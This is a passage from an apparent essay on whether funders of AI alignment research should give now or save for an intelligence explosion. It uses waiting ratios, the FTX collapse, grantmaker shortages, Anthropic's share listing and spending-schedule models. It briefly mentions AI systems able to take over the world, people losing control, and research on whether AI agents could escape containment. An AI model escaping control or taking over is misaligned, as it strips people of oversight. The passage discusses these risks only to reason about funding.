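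However, the chance that people keep their influence probably depends on speed as well. Forethought's note on short timelines predicts that the later AI automates AI research, the more gradually it will improve afterwards. People would therefore keep their influence longest in the slow case, where research has barely become cheaper. If the chance is 10% in the fast case and 60% in the slow one, it averages 35%, well above the break-even point. But the ratio is just 0.66, so saving is justified only if people keep their influence in the fast case.

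Carol N would spend now, while people still have some power. MacAskill has suggested that a donor could have an aligned AI system run a foundation, but she replies that waiting until AI is even better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and Carol N thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. A commenter under her post quoted a harsher version of the case for spending early from Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that by the time the saved money is spent, either people will have lost, or they will be winning with plenty of funding and "the points of highest leverage will be gone".

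Mowshowitz leaves out the period in between, the one MacAskill and Davidson have in mind. In the comments on ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), Jackson Wagner compares it with the periods before and after. Today much of the work is neglected, but it's hard to tell what matters. During the transition, the important problems will be clearer and donors will probably have more money, but so will everyone else. After superintelligence, money may mean little and the future may already be fixed. Wagner favors spending before that last period, which is compatible with saving for the transition. In the same discussion, Tristan Cook, who wrote the spending model with Corlouer, is more pessimistic. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people lose control or die, and that saved capital probably won't be useful, so he favors spending at a higher rate, but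 not spending everything at the last minute.

Carol N thinks a difference in goals explains much of the dispute. In her account, MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, some possible futures will be vastly better than others, so steering toward the best one matters more than improving the odds of survival. Many of the choices that determine which future we get may come during or after the explosion, when saved money could still affect them. A funder of alignment research has a narrower goal and an earlier deadline. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord called the arrival of AI systems capable of taking over the world "the deadline for alignment". If the first such system has goals its developers didn't intend, money saved for a later stage of the explosion can't pay for the research that would have prevented this.

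## How resources saved for later can go unspent

Even with plenty of time left, a saved dollar does nothing for alignment research until somebody spends it on that research. The last factor in the waiting ratio is the chance that this happens, which was 50% in the three-year example. With the other numbers unchanged, the funder should save only if this chance is above 41%, so a modest overestimate would reverse the answer.

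Saved money can fail to reach research in five ways. In any year, the money can be lost or its holder's goals can change. When the time comes to spend it, the holder may hesitate too long, have too few people to distribute it, or find that an AI developer won't sell what she wants to buy.

### How small losses add up

If a funder has a 10% chance each year of losing her money or her purpose, she has a 90% chance of still having both after one year, 81% after two and 59% after five. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

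| Yearly chance of loss | Chance left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

Suppose she plans to save for three years, with a 2% yearly chance that the money disappears and a 5% yearly chance that she changes her mind about what it is for. That leaves an 81% chance that the money is still there for its original purpose. She then has an 80% chance of acting in time, enough staff to place 80% of the money, and an 80% chance that a developer will sell her what she needs. Multiplying these four figures gives 41%, and the waiting ratio is 1.00. None of the five risks is alarming alone, but together they cancel the whole gain from research becoming ten times cheaper.

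Over three years, the obstacles at the end matter more than the yearly risks. If she eliminated both yearly risks, the ratio would rise to 1.24. If she raised each of the three 80% figures to 95%, it would rise to 1.67. Over ten years, the yearly risks alone would leave only 49%, about as bad as the three obstacles at the end combined.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the obstacles are independent. They may instead occur together, in a crisis where funders freeze and developers close off their models. The chance of getting past all three would then be closer to 80% than to 51%, and the ratio would be about 1.56. But such crises are more likely when AI progress is fast, which is also when AI labor would be cheapest, so the average would overstate how much research she could buy.

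### The FTX fortune

The largest loss of money meant for this field came within weeks of Cook and Corlouer publishing their spending model on October 24, 2022. They estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion. They attributed $17 billion, more than half, to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, $8.2 billion to Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and $7.1 billion to others. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

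Hardly any of his money had reached AI safety by then. Cook and Corlouer noted that his foundation's Future Fund had granted about $31 million for work on AI risk in a little over a year. They assumed that at least a tenth of his wealth was meant for that work, so the spending rate was at most 1.9%, and about 98% of the money went unspent. Faster giving would have put more of it to use, though creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim recent gifts.

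The collapse also weakened the evidence that this kind of money grows quickly. Cook and Corlouer assumed a starting growth rate of 20% a year, partly because the movement's money had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. They calculated this as 21% a year, although their figures give 17% or 18%. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the mid-2022 total is $15.3 billion and the growth rate is about 6%. The three-year example also assumes 20% growth. At 6%, its waiting ratio is 0.83, and the funder should spend now.

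A funder with a diversified portfolio of shares doesn't run this kind of risk. But a donor who hopes to multiply her money tenfold or more before an intelligence explosion has to concentrate it in a few companies, which exposes her to a milder version of the risk. The same goes for a funder who buys AI shares as a hedge against AI labor becoming expensive.

### When the holder wants something else

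Value drift is harder to count than bankruptcies because donors who lose interest in a cause rarely announce it. The 5% annual rate above is a guess. Institutions can drift too, and people may disagree about whether they have.

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He left its board in 2018 and had stopped paying by 2020. He later sued, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had misled him and turned a charity into a profit-seeking company. In *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026) report that OpenAI and Microsoft said Musk had supported a for-profit arm and was suing because he had failed to take control.

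Much of the argument was about what Musk had asked for when he gave the money. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, the defense told jurors that no testimony or evidence showed any restrictions on his donations. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Whatever the jurors' reasons, a donor who puts a gift's conditions in writing doesn't have to prove years later that they existed.

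At the same trial, a former OpenAI employee, Campbell, described a change in the company's priorities. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that at the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve its AGI Readiness Team. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and she left. She testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work. She also said the Superalignment team ended at about that time, although Kahn had reported its end in May.

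### Waiting past the moment

Someone saving money for later can keep both the money and the original purpose and still wait too long to spend it. *Pay It Forward?* (Galle, 2016), a law review article that draws on more than 200,000 yearly observations of private American foundations, treats it as a problem that their spending rises and falls with the economy. A foundation that cuts back in a recession keeps more of its money when more people need it.

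Alignment funders who save for later would have to spend most of their money during a crisis. Cook and Corlouer's model includes a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn that advanced AI is a known, short time away. They guessed that this warning would last half a year, with a 90% range from one month to two years, and that funders could spend only 10% of their money in that time, with a range from 1% to 50%. Funders might doubt that the alarm was real, hold assets that are hard to sell, or be unable to complete the transactions fast enough.

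The 50% in the three-year example is at the top of that range. At 10%, the waiting ratio would be 0.24. Cook and Corlouer also expected late spending to achieve little. Their numbers imply that spending ten times as much produces about twice as much new research in ordinary times, but only about 12% more during the fire alarm. They reasoned that only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the AI company, would then have the information and tools to do useful work.

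They made these guesses in 2022, before AI agents could do research tasks for a few dollars an hour. They say a user who expects a gradual transition with very capable AI tools can set the returns in this period much higher. Cheap AI labor could make money spent late much more useful than they assumed, but it wouldn't make funders decide faster. Applicants for AI safety grants complain of waiting three to six months for an answer, which could take up all of a half-year warning.

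### Too few people to give it away

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, expected to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026. In May its staff said they could not hire enough grantmakers, who find projects, check them and decide on funding. They expected a new grantmaker to give out at least $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. When they hire one fewer, they said, the money usually sits in an account for another year. They often hire fewer people than planned, and they had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

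Some readers weren't convinced. One named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed to another fund that gives away millions and brings in temporary evaluators for a month or two, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works. A staff member replied that some of these groups want money from other sources, some could use more money but not as well as other grantees, and others are waiting for someone to have time to look at them. Staff also spend much of their time identifying gaps in the field and persuading someone to start a project to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

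The disagreement is partly about how much careful checking is worth. If a quick grant does three-quarters as much good as a careful one, it is the better choice when the careful one has more than a one-in-four chance of coming too late. So funders with shorter timelines should be more willing to decide quickly.

A related argument is that hiring alone can't solve the problem, because ordinary grantmaking needs about ten times the people to give out ten times the money. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious grantmaking in AI safety. If each gave out $30 million to $100 million a year, a funder who wanted to give out $10 billion in six months would need between 200 and 670 of them.

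Those who make this argument want funders to pay for results instead of choosing recipients. One way is a prize, such as the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight. Competing teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Another way is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidize pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers supplied the vaccines.

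But a prize needs a result that judges can recognize, such as a spacecraft reaching space twice in two weeks. In alignment research, the problems with clear tests are also the ones AI agents already handle well, and a prize for solving a problem without a clear test would need experts to judge the entries. A prize can also expire without a winner, as Google's prize for a private Moon landing did.

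Buying AI labor directly would take fewer grants, but it would depend on a developer's willingness to sell.

### When the seller refuses

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is the clearest case of a resource set aside for alignment that never arrived. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so the team would need much of its computing power late. OpenAI closed the team ten months into the four-year promise. Even with even delivery from the first day, about four-fifths of the computing power would still have been undelivered.

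Kahn's reporting helps explain why the promise was so weak. The team received computing power through OpenAI's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Teams could ask for more between reviews, but Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told this team that its requests had been denied. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and the team lost Sutskever, the only leader with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

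Even a promise with exact yearly amounts would have needed someone outside the company with the right to enforce it, because a team of employees can't easily sue its own employer. A foundation with a contract can sue the company, although the lawsuit might well outlast crunch time.

Developers may also refuse outsiders full access to their models for good reasons. For example, a company that finds its strongest model is dangerously good at breaking into computer systems might give the full model only to a few chosen testers and sell everyone else a version that refuses to help with hacking.

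Most alignment research doesn't need a model that can break into computer systems, but a study of whether AI agents could escape containment probably does. A funder who wasn't among the testers given access to such a model couldn't pay for that study, however much money they had. Since more capable models are more dangerous, developers may restrict access most tightly in crunch time.

### Binding the money

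As one remedy, Forethought suggests that a donor could irrevocably give her funds to an independent foundation whose constitution binds it to a purpose. This protects the money from her own change of heart, but not from the people who run the foundation.

Formal authority over an institution may not be enough to control it either. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its power to dismiss Altman, but the staff rebelled, Altman came back, and several of the directors who had dismissed him stepped down. The directors could not enforce their decision against the people whose work the institution depended on. A foundation that only holds investments and makes grants is less vulnerable to a staff revolt, which is a reason to keep the money apart from any organization that also builds AI.

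The usual limits on a foundation's spending would also make it hard to spend quickly in crunch time. Galle found that donors almost always write terms that stop managers from spending more than a small part of a gift in any year. In more than a dozen American states, spending more than about 7% of the assets in one year is presumed to breach the managers' duty to make the money last, and foundations in states that adopted such laws now spend more slowly. Managers can rebut the presumption, but cautious ones won't want to. A foundation that kept to 7% could spend only about a fifth of its assets in three years. Using that fraction as the last factor in the three-year example would give a waiting ratio of 0.47.

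Galle accepts that charities may sensibly save for times of great need, but argues that they must then be free to spend heavily when the need arrives. A donor who saves for crunch time should therefore set a date by which the foundation must have spent everything and put no limit on yearly spending, which is the opposite of the usual terms. She should also keep the foundation's purpose broad, because one that had bound itself in 2014 to study the AI designs of the day could not have paid for research on today's language models.

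A donor-advised fund is simpler. Once she has paid into it, she can't take the money back to buy a house. But the organization that runs the account almost always follows her advice, because it would otherwise attract no new donors. If she loses interest in alignment, she can send the money to an opera company. If she hesitates, she is under no pressure to spend, because she already has her tax relief. Since the fund can pay only charities, she would need a charity ready to buy AI labor on her behalf.

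### Deciding the moment in advance

A donor who fears she will hesitate can choose in advance an event that will oblige her to start spending. The event could be a date, or a published measurement of how much AI research AI systems can do. It shouldn't depend on her own judgment, because a person who is reluctant to spend can find reasons to think the moment hasn't come.

The trigger also has to go off early enough to leave time for spending. If a funder can spend only 10% of her original money every half-year, as Cook and Corlouer guessed for the fire alarm, she needs a little over two years to reach the 41% at which saving breaks even, and five years to spend it all. If she expects advanced AI in 2030, the trigger would have had to go off in 2025 for her to spend everything in time.

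A trigger that goes off too early also wastes some of the money's value. In the three-year example, a dollar spent at the right moment buys 3.46 times as much useful research as a dollar spent now, provided there is still time. If the trigger goes off immediately by mistake, the funder gets 1 unit of research per dollar instead of 3.46, but if it goes off too late, she gets nothing. She should therefore prefer a sensitive trigger, and she can limit the damage from a false alarm by releasing the money in stages, perhaps a quarter each time AI systems pass another agreed level.

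A trigger prevents hesitation by committing her to spend, but she may still have nobody to assess projects and no developer willing to sell.

### Learning to spend by spending

Small grants now can remove some of those obstacles. Suppose a funder has $100 million but could place only $10 million of it in a final half-year. She hires and trains grantmakers at a hypothetical cost of $1 million each over three years. At the lower rate that Coefficient Giving expects, each can place $15 million in that half-year. With two grantmakers, she could place $40 million of the remaining $98 million, and the waiting ratio would rise from 0.24 to 0.99. With three, she could place $55 million of $97 million, and the ratio would be 1.37, which would favor saving over spending now.

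This holds only if the new grantmakers find enough good projects and still work for her three years later. Coefficient Giving's trouble in filling its posts suggests that neither $1 million nor three years guarantees a good grantmaker. That is also why the funder should pay for projects as well as grantmakers. Cook and Corlouer expect grants that start new projects to make later spending more effective, because more groups will be able to use the money.

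She can also test the purchase she is saving for. For a few hundred thousand dollars, she could pay a research group to run AI agents on an alignment problem, with a contract for access to a developer's best model. She would learn whether the developer honors the contract, how much of the cost goes to checking the agents' work, and whether the group could use ten times as much money. If it couldn't, she would still have time to find one that could, or to spend the money on people.

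## What other funders will spend

Even a funder who has tested her plans and trained her staff can't judge how much good her money will do without knowing what other donors will fund. When a field is short of money, $500,000 might start a promising research group. Once other donors have funded all the promising groups, the same $500,000 goes to a weaker one, or to a good one that already has enough.

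Stein-Perlman's rule of thumb is that doubling yearly spending on AI safety would roughly halve the value of the next dollar. The waiting ratio of 1.21 in the three-year example assumes that other funders will spend as much per year three years from now as they do today. If they spend twice as much by then, the ratio falls to 0.60. Saving is the better choice only if their spending grows by less than 21%.

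### When the others spend first

Trammell modeled funders of the same cause who differ in patience. Each funder has a fixed budget, decides only when to spend it, and benefits from the others' spending as well as its own.

Suppose an impatient foundation and a patient donor both earn 5% a year, and each doubling of yearly spending does the same amount of extra good. The foundation discounts future benefits by 7% a year and the donor by 1%. Acting alone, the foundation spends about 7% of its remaining money each year, so its fund shrinks and its spending falls by about 2% a year. Each year the donor waits, her money grows by 5%, and each dollar does about 2% more good because the cause has less funding. After subtracting her 1% discount, she gains about 6% a year by waiting.

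So she invests everything while the foundation spends. Because the foundation knows that she will pay later, it can spend even faster and use up its budget. If they settle their plans in advance and start with equal budgets, she takes over after about 30 years. If she starts with a tenth of the foundation's money, she waits about 61 years, and if she starts with a hundredth, she waits about 94 years.

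Trammell found that even a slight difference in patience can produce this split. A small funder gains the most from acting patiently. As her share of the money shrinks toward zero, she would give up almost her whole budget rather than follow a less patient schedule. He considers the extreme case of a donor who invests for centuries until she holds a substantial share of the world's wealth. If funders can instead react to each other's spending as they go, many outcomes are possible, and in some of them no funder could do better without another doing worse.

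The donor gains from waiting because the foundation's spending falls. If that spending rose faster than her investments grew, she would lose by waiting. Under Stein-Perlman's rule, if a donor's money grows by 20% in a year while everyone else's spending doubles, giving at the end of the year has 60% as much effect as giving at the start.

### When the largest donors arrive late

Spending on alignment research seems likely to rise. In spring 2026, Stein-Perlman estimated that AI safety nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year and that almost $100 billion was available for the field, mostly in Anthropic shares. He mentioned that another reasonable person put the available total at about $40 billion. He expected spending to reach around $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's staff could sell their shares freely.

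If donors spread the money over ten years and it didn't grow, $40 billion would provide $4 billion a year and $100 billion would provide $10 billion. The table applies these amounts to the three-year example. The middle column follows Stein-Perlman's rule. The last column assumes that each doubling reduces the value of the next dollar by only a quarter, which might happen if funders could buy AI labor instead of finding more people.

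| Yearly spending by others in three years | Waiting ratio if each doubling halves the next dollar's value | Waiting ratio if each doubling cuts it by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| $2 billion | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| $4 billion | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| $10 billion | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Stein-Perlman also calculated that about $2 billion today would cover eight years of the field's present costs of $1 billion a year, because the money would grow until it was spent. This works if money doubles every year, since the second year's payment then takes $500 million today, the third year's $250 million, and so on. He thinks a good investor can expect returns of that size, and that donors have about 30 times as much money as existing organizations can use.

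Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold for $83 each and ended the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That price values the company at about $1.3 trillion, not counting shares that employees and others may still receive.

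Most existing Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027 at the latest, before they can sell all their shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The cofounders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

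Anthropic's seven cofounders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An estimate from earlier in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, put those pledges at $37.8 billion. The same percentage of the company was worth about $128 billion at the end of the first day of trading. The pledges are worth less than that because Anthropic has issued new shares since the estimate, so the founders now own a smaller percentage.

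### Whether the new money will reach the field

Other donors' money lowers the value of a dollar given to alignment research only if they spend it on alignment research too. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders could give to any cause. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected some disappointment, because few people under 40 have given away tens of millions of dollars after a sudden windfall. American donors can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of their income each year, which encourages them to give slowly. Some may put shares in a donor-advised fund and leave the money there for years.

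The shares could also fall. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

Another commenter recalled that when donors expected money from FTX, many people left their jobs to start AI safety groups. When the money disappeared, more groups had to compete for the remaining grants. A donor who gives away everything now because she expects a lot of money from other funders will have nothing left to give if it doesn't come.

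She doesn't have to be confident that other funders will spend much more, though. Suppose they might be spending $10 billion a year in three years, and otherwise will still be spending $1 billion. Under Stein-Perlman's rule, spending now is better in the three-year example if the chance of the larger amount is above 19%. If the chance is 50%, the ratio is 0.67.

The largest funders also expect the new money. If they moved their spending forward until a dollar did as much good this year as in any later year, a smaller donor would have no reason to hurry. A commenter used this argument to doubt that the value of a gift would fall sharply within a year. However, Coefficient Giving can't find enough grantmakers to spend much faster, and Stein-Perlman thinks its main donor should be spending faster. That leaves room for others to give early.

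How much the new money will crowd out a particular donor depends on what the new donors choose to fund. Several people who predict large donations from Anthropic's staff think most will go to technical safety research, which would affect alignment funders more than funders of political campaigns. Within alignment research, work that people at AI companies tend to undervalue may stay short of money even if total funding grows tenfold.

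### Investment returns that other donors share

MacAskill knows that more money is coming. In the podcast episode with Davidson, Forethought lists crowding out by new money among the considerations against his case for waiting, along with the risk that spending too much attracts people who only want the money. His case rests partly on investment returns, which he thinks could plausibly be 10- to 100-fold and which stock prices don't seem to reflect.

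Gains that large have happened before. One commenter calculated that an investor who put equal amounts of her own and borrowed money into Nvidia in January 2021 would have had about 40 times as much in under five years, but warned that it is easy to pick a winner in hindsight. A tenfold rise from here would make Anthropic worth $13 trillion, and a hundredfold rise would make it worth roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The most optimistic of the analysts quoted by The Tech Portal set a two-year target of $155, 1.6 times the first day's closing price. Returns of 100-fold would therefore have to come from smaller companies, heavy borrowing, or an intelligence explosion that made the whole economy many times larger.

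A reader of the Manifund post argued that if such returns were easy to get, everyone able to earn them should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Manifund replied that AI investments might well do much better than the wider market, but that philanthropic giving would grow far more.

Carol N explains why with an example. A donor can give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all philanthropic funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold. But the people who will give later, many of them staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, already own AI shares. By the time the donor has $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that the later givers are waiting to give will have become $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of the funding.

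If AI shares rise tenfold, a saved dollar becomes ten dollars, but other donors also spend ten times as much. Under Stein-Perlman's rule, each dollar then does a tenth as much good, so the gain cancels out. The same is true if the shares rise a hundredfold. The donor gains from a rise in AI shares only to the extent that other donors don't own them or don't spend the proceeds.

The $100 billion a year in the example is probably too high for alignment research, since Stein-Perlman's estimate for AI safety is $100 billion in total. If the other donors spent that over ten years, they would give $10 billion a year at today's prices, or $100 billion a year after a tenfold rise. The donor's $10 billion would then be 9% of the total instead of 1%, still well below the half she could supply today.

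MacAskill's reply is stronger if each doubling of spending takes less off the value of the next dollar during an intelligence explosion than it does now. Total spending in Carol N's example rises about 500-fold, from $2 billion to just over $1 trillion. Under Stein-Perlman's rule, a dollar saved and multiplied by ten would do about 2% as much good as a dollar given now. If each doubling took only 23% off the value of the next dollar, the two would do equal good, and cheaper research would then favor waiting. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to replace the staff that organizations can't hire today, which is a reason to expect a smaller loss per doubling. But a trillion dollars a year is about 25 times what Anthropic was spending on computing in late 2026. Buyers on that scale would push up the price of AI labor, so they would get much less for each dollar than a single funder would.

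The same reasoning gives a donor who saves a reason to own something other than AI shares. Suppose the other donors plan to spend $10 billion a year at today's share prices, and AI shares are equally likely to rise tenfold or lose four-fifths of their value. A dollar kept in AI shares has a tenth of the effect of a dollar spent now in either case, because her money and theirs rise and fall together. A dollar in other investments that grows by 20% has almost no effect after a boom, but after a crash it has 60% of the effect of a dollar spent now. On average it does about three times as much as the dollar in AI shares. However, Cotra suggested AI shares as protection against expensive AI labor, and the same investment can't provide both kinds of protection. Most of the gain from other investments also comes after a crash, when advanced AI may be further off and the research less urgent.

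### How much to give before the end of 2029

A donor with $10 billion who followed the draft's suggestion of 5% would give $500 million over a little more than three years, or about $160 million a year. If the donor instead gave the 30% to 50% that Carol N favors on Manifund over the same period, that would be $1 billion to $1.6 billion a year, at least as much as all AI safety nonprofits spend now.

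MacAskill would keep giving in the meantime. By Carol N's account, he thinks today's good opportunities are perhaps worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He distinguishes ordinary giving, investing to give more in the coming years, and spending now in ways that let a donor give more effectively at the crucial time. He expects the last of these to look best often. Carol N partly agrees, but she thinks ordinary giving has much the same effect. A grant that starts an organization gives it time to work out what to do and earn people's trust, so it can use a larger grant later. So they disagree mainly about how many of today's grants prepare the field in this way.

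They also disagree about whether a donor can find enough to fund. Carol N points to the $20 billion she expects people to spend on the 2026 American elections, and suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's own program, which lets chosen people make grants with other people's money. Manifund would gain from that advice. Elections may matter a great deal for how governments handle AI, but spending on them doesn't fund alignment research. These examples don't show that the field could use billions of dollars a year now.

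A single percentage is risky as general advice because each side's advice works best for a donor when few others follow it. If donors with $100 billion in total all gave 5% before the end of 2029, the field would get about $1.6 billion a year and then a huge amount at the end. If they all gave 40%, it would get about $13 billion a year, and under Stein-Perlman's rule the next dollar would be worth about a thirteenth of what it is today.

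A donor may also learn something by waiting. After seeing an appeal for AI company shareholders to give now, one person worked through an example with invented numbers. In the example, she thinks $1 for her favorite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for it in a year. But in a year she may have found a better project, so $1.40 that she can spend on anything is just as good. She should therefore wait if she expects a return above 40%, rather than 70%. Another reader answered that people learn mostly from work that somebody has funded, so donors would learn much less if they all waited.

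### Why small donors have less reason to wait

In Trammell's model, small funders gain most from waiting, but Forethought describes the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors. The two claims are compatible because a small donor's best timing depends on when other funders spend. She hardly changes the value of money in any year, so she should put all of hers into the year when a dollar does the most good, which is late if others spend early and vice versa. A large donor lowers the value of her own later dollars as she spends, so she has to spread her money across years.

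Suppose the rest of the field spends $1 billion this year and $2 billion in three years. With the other numbers from the three-year example, the waiting ratio is 0.60, so a donor with $100,000 should give it all now. If a donor with $10 billion did the same, total spending this year would rise from $1 billion to $11 billion, and her last dollar would do an eleventh as much good as her first. She should instead spend about $6.2 billion now and save $3.8 billion. If others were still spending only $1 billion in three years, the ratio would be 1.21. The small donor should then save everything, while the large one should still spend about $5.8 billion now.

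The exact amounts shouldn't be taken seriously, since no one could place $6 billion well in a year. But they explain why Founders Pledge thought its advice to wait applied less to very large budgets, while MacAskill thinks his advice to wait applies less to small ones. Founders Pledge expected later gifts to be better, and a small donor can hold all her money for them. In AI safety, a wave of new money is coming, and only a small donor can give everything before it arrives.

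A donor deciding how much to give in December 2025 gave a smaller example. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and the donor has $200,000 to give. If the first $100,000 goes to the charity this year, the second $100,000 would add about 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. The donor, who usually gave 50%, was considering dipping into savings to give more. This reasoning drew on the donor's regret at not having given more to 80,000 Hours before a large foundation began funding it.

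Small donors can also pay for things that large foundations avoid for legal or reputational reasons. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollar it spends on its own AI safety grants. Thousands of newly rich employees will be able to fund the same projects, so this advantage may shrink as they start to give.

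### How the risk of extinction divides the two sides

The chance that people lose control before a donor spends her savings lowers the expected value of those savings, but by less than people sometimes suggest. If her money grows tenfold and there is an 80% chance of a catastrophe that makes it useless, a saved dollar is still worth two dollars in expectation. So a donor could be very pessimistic and still save, if returns were that high and other people's giving didn't cancel them out. One reader of Carol N's post complained that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the podcast. A high risk matters more because money spent now could reduce it than because it lowers the value of savings.

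The value of preventing extinction depends on how good the future will be if people survive. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of survival is 80%. If a typical future in which people survive is worth 10, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.1. Making the best future one point more likely, given survival, gains 0.72, about seven times as much. If a typical future is worth 80, the same two changes gain 0.8 and 0.16, so cutting the risk of extinction is five times as valuable.

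Carol N thinks MacAskill's view is like the first case. Mowshowitz's harsh criticism of saving makes more sense in the second case, especially for someone who also thinks a catastrophe is likely.

A donor can accept MacAskill's view of the future and still spend early on alignment, because people who have lost control of AI can't steer toward any future. She could spend part of her budget before the new donors arrive, on work that reduces the risk of losing control, and invest the rest to shape what comes after. She would still have to consider who else will fund each part.

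## Spending schedules calculated from the framework

A waiting ratio applies only to the next dollar. To plan a whole budget, a funder needs a spending schedule, which sets the share she spends each year. She finds the best schedule by modeling how spending turns into research and choosing the schedule that produces the most research. The simplest useful model has only two dates.

### Two periods

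Suppose a funder can spend now and once more in three years. She spends a share x of her budget now and saves the rest. In the three-year example, a saved dollar buys 17.28 times as much labor as a dollar spent now, while the lower value of late work and the two chances (that there is still time and that the money reaches research) multiply to 0.07. The research she can expect is

research = x^n + 0.07 × (17.28 × (1 − x))^n

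The exponent n measures diminishing returns. At n = 1, twice the labor produces twice the research, and at lower values it produces less than twice.

| n | What a doubling of labor adds | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 93% |

At n = 1, a saved dollar does 1.21 times as much good as a dollar spent now, no matter how much the funder has already saved, so she saves everything. When n is below 1, the first dollars spent in each period do the most good, so she wants to spend some in both. These diminishing returns alone would push her toward an even split, so they can't explain why she should spend 87% now at n = 0.8.

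Diminishing returns also reduce the benefit of saving. Having 17.28 times as much labor produces 17.28 times as much research at n = 1, 9.8 times at 0.8 and only 2.4 times at 0.3. Diminishing returns don't change the 0.07, because a 30% chance of being too late reduces the expected result by 30% whatever its size. Saving everything therefore gives her 1.21 times as much research as spending everything now at n = 1, 0.68 times as much at 0.8 and 0.16 times as much at 0.3.

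Stein-Perlman's rule, in which a doubling halves the value of the next dollar, corresponds to n close to 0. The best share to spend now is then 1 ÷ 1.07, or 93%. The 17.28 drops out, so neither the growth of her money nor the falling price of research affects how much she should save. In earlier calculations with this rule, the value of a dollar fell as funders spent more dollars. Here it falls as they buy more research, so cheap labor uses up the best projects sooner. This version fits if good questions are scarce, and the earlier one fits if cheaper labor also makes more questions worth asking.

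Where the formula discounts late work matters almost as much. It multiplies the finished research from late work by one fifth. If the discount means that five late hours do the work of one early hour, the formula should instead multiply the late hours by one fifth before applying the power. The best share to spend now then falls to 7% at n = 0.95, 57% at n = 0.8 and 72% at n = 0.3.

A funder who doesn't know n risks less by spending too much than by saving too much. If she plans for n = 0.8 and n is actually 0.95, she gets about 4% less research than she could have. If she plans for 0.95 and n is actually 0.8, she gets 14% less.

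The formula also applies to the dispute over how much to give before the end of 2029, a period of about three years. MacAskill's draft figure of 5% is the best share if n = 0.967, and the 30% to 50% that Carol N prefers is best at values from 0.949 down to 0.933. Nobody can measure diminishing returns precisely enough to tell these values apart. If the donor's money grows tenfold instead of 1.73-fold, as MacAskill thinks it could, 5% is best at n = 0.74 and 50% at 0.58. Both positions then look more reasonable, but no evidence could narrow the range of n enough to decide between them.

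So far, n has been the same in both periods, but Forethought's case for waiting implies that it will rise once AI systems can replace staff. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an episode with MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, again discusses the value of buying AI labor during the intelligence explosion. Keeping n at 0.3 for money spent now and raising it to 0.8 for money spent later lowers the best share to spend now from 93% to 37%. If AI labor has no diminishing returns, the best share drops to 14%.

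When the exponents differ, as they do for these last two figures, the answer depends on the amount of research that counts as 1. The 37% assumes that hiring and AI labor give equal results at the amount of research the whole budget would buy today. If they are already equal at a tenth of that amount, the best share falls to 8%. So a funder would have to guess both how well AI labor absorbs money and the scale at which it overtakes hiring.

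### Dickens's even spending

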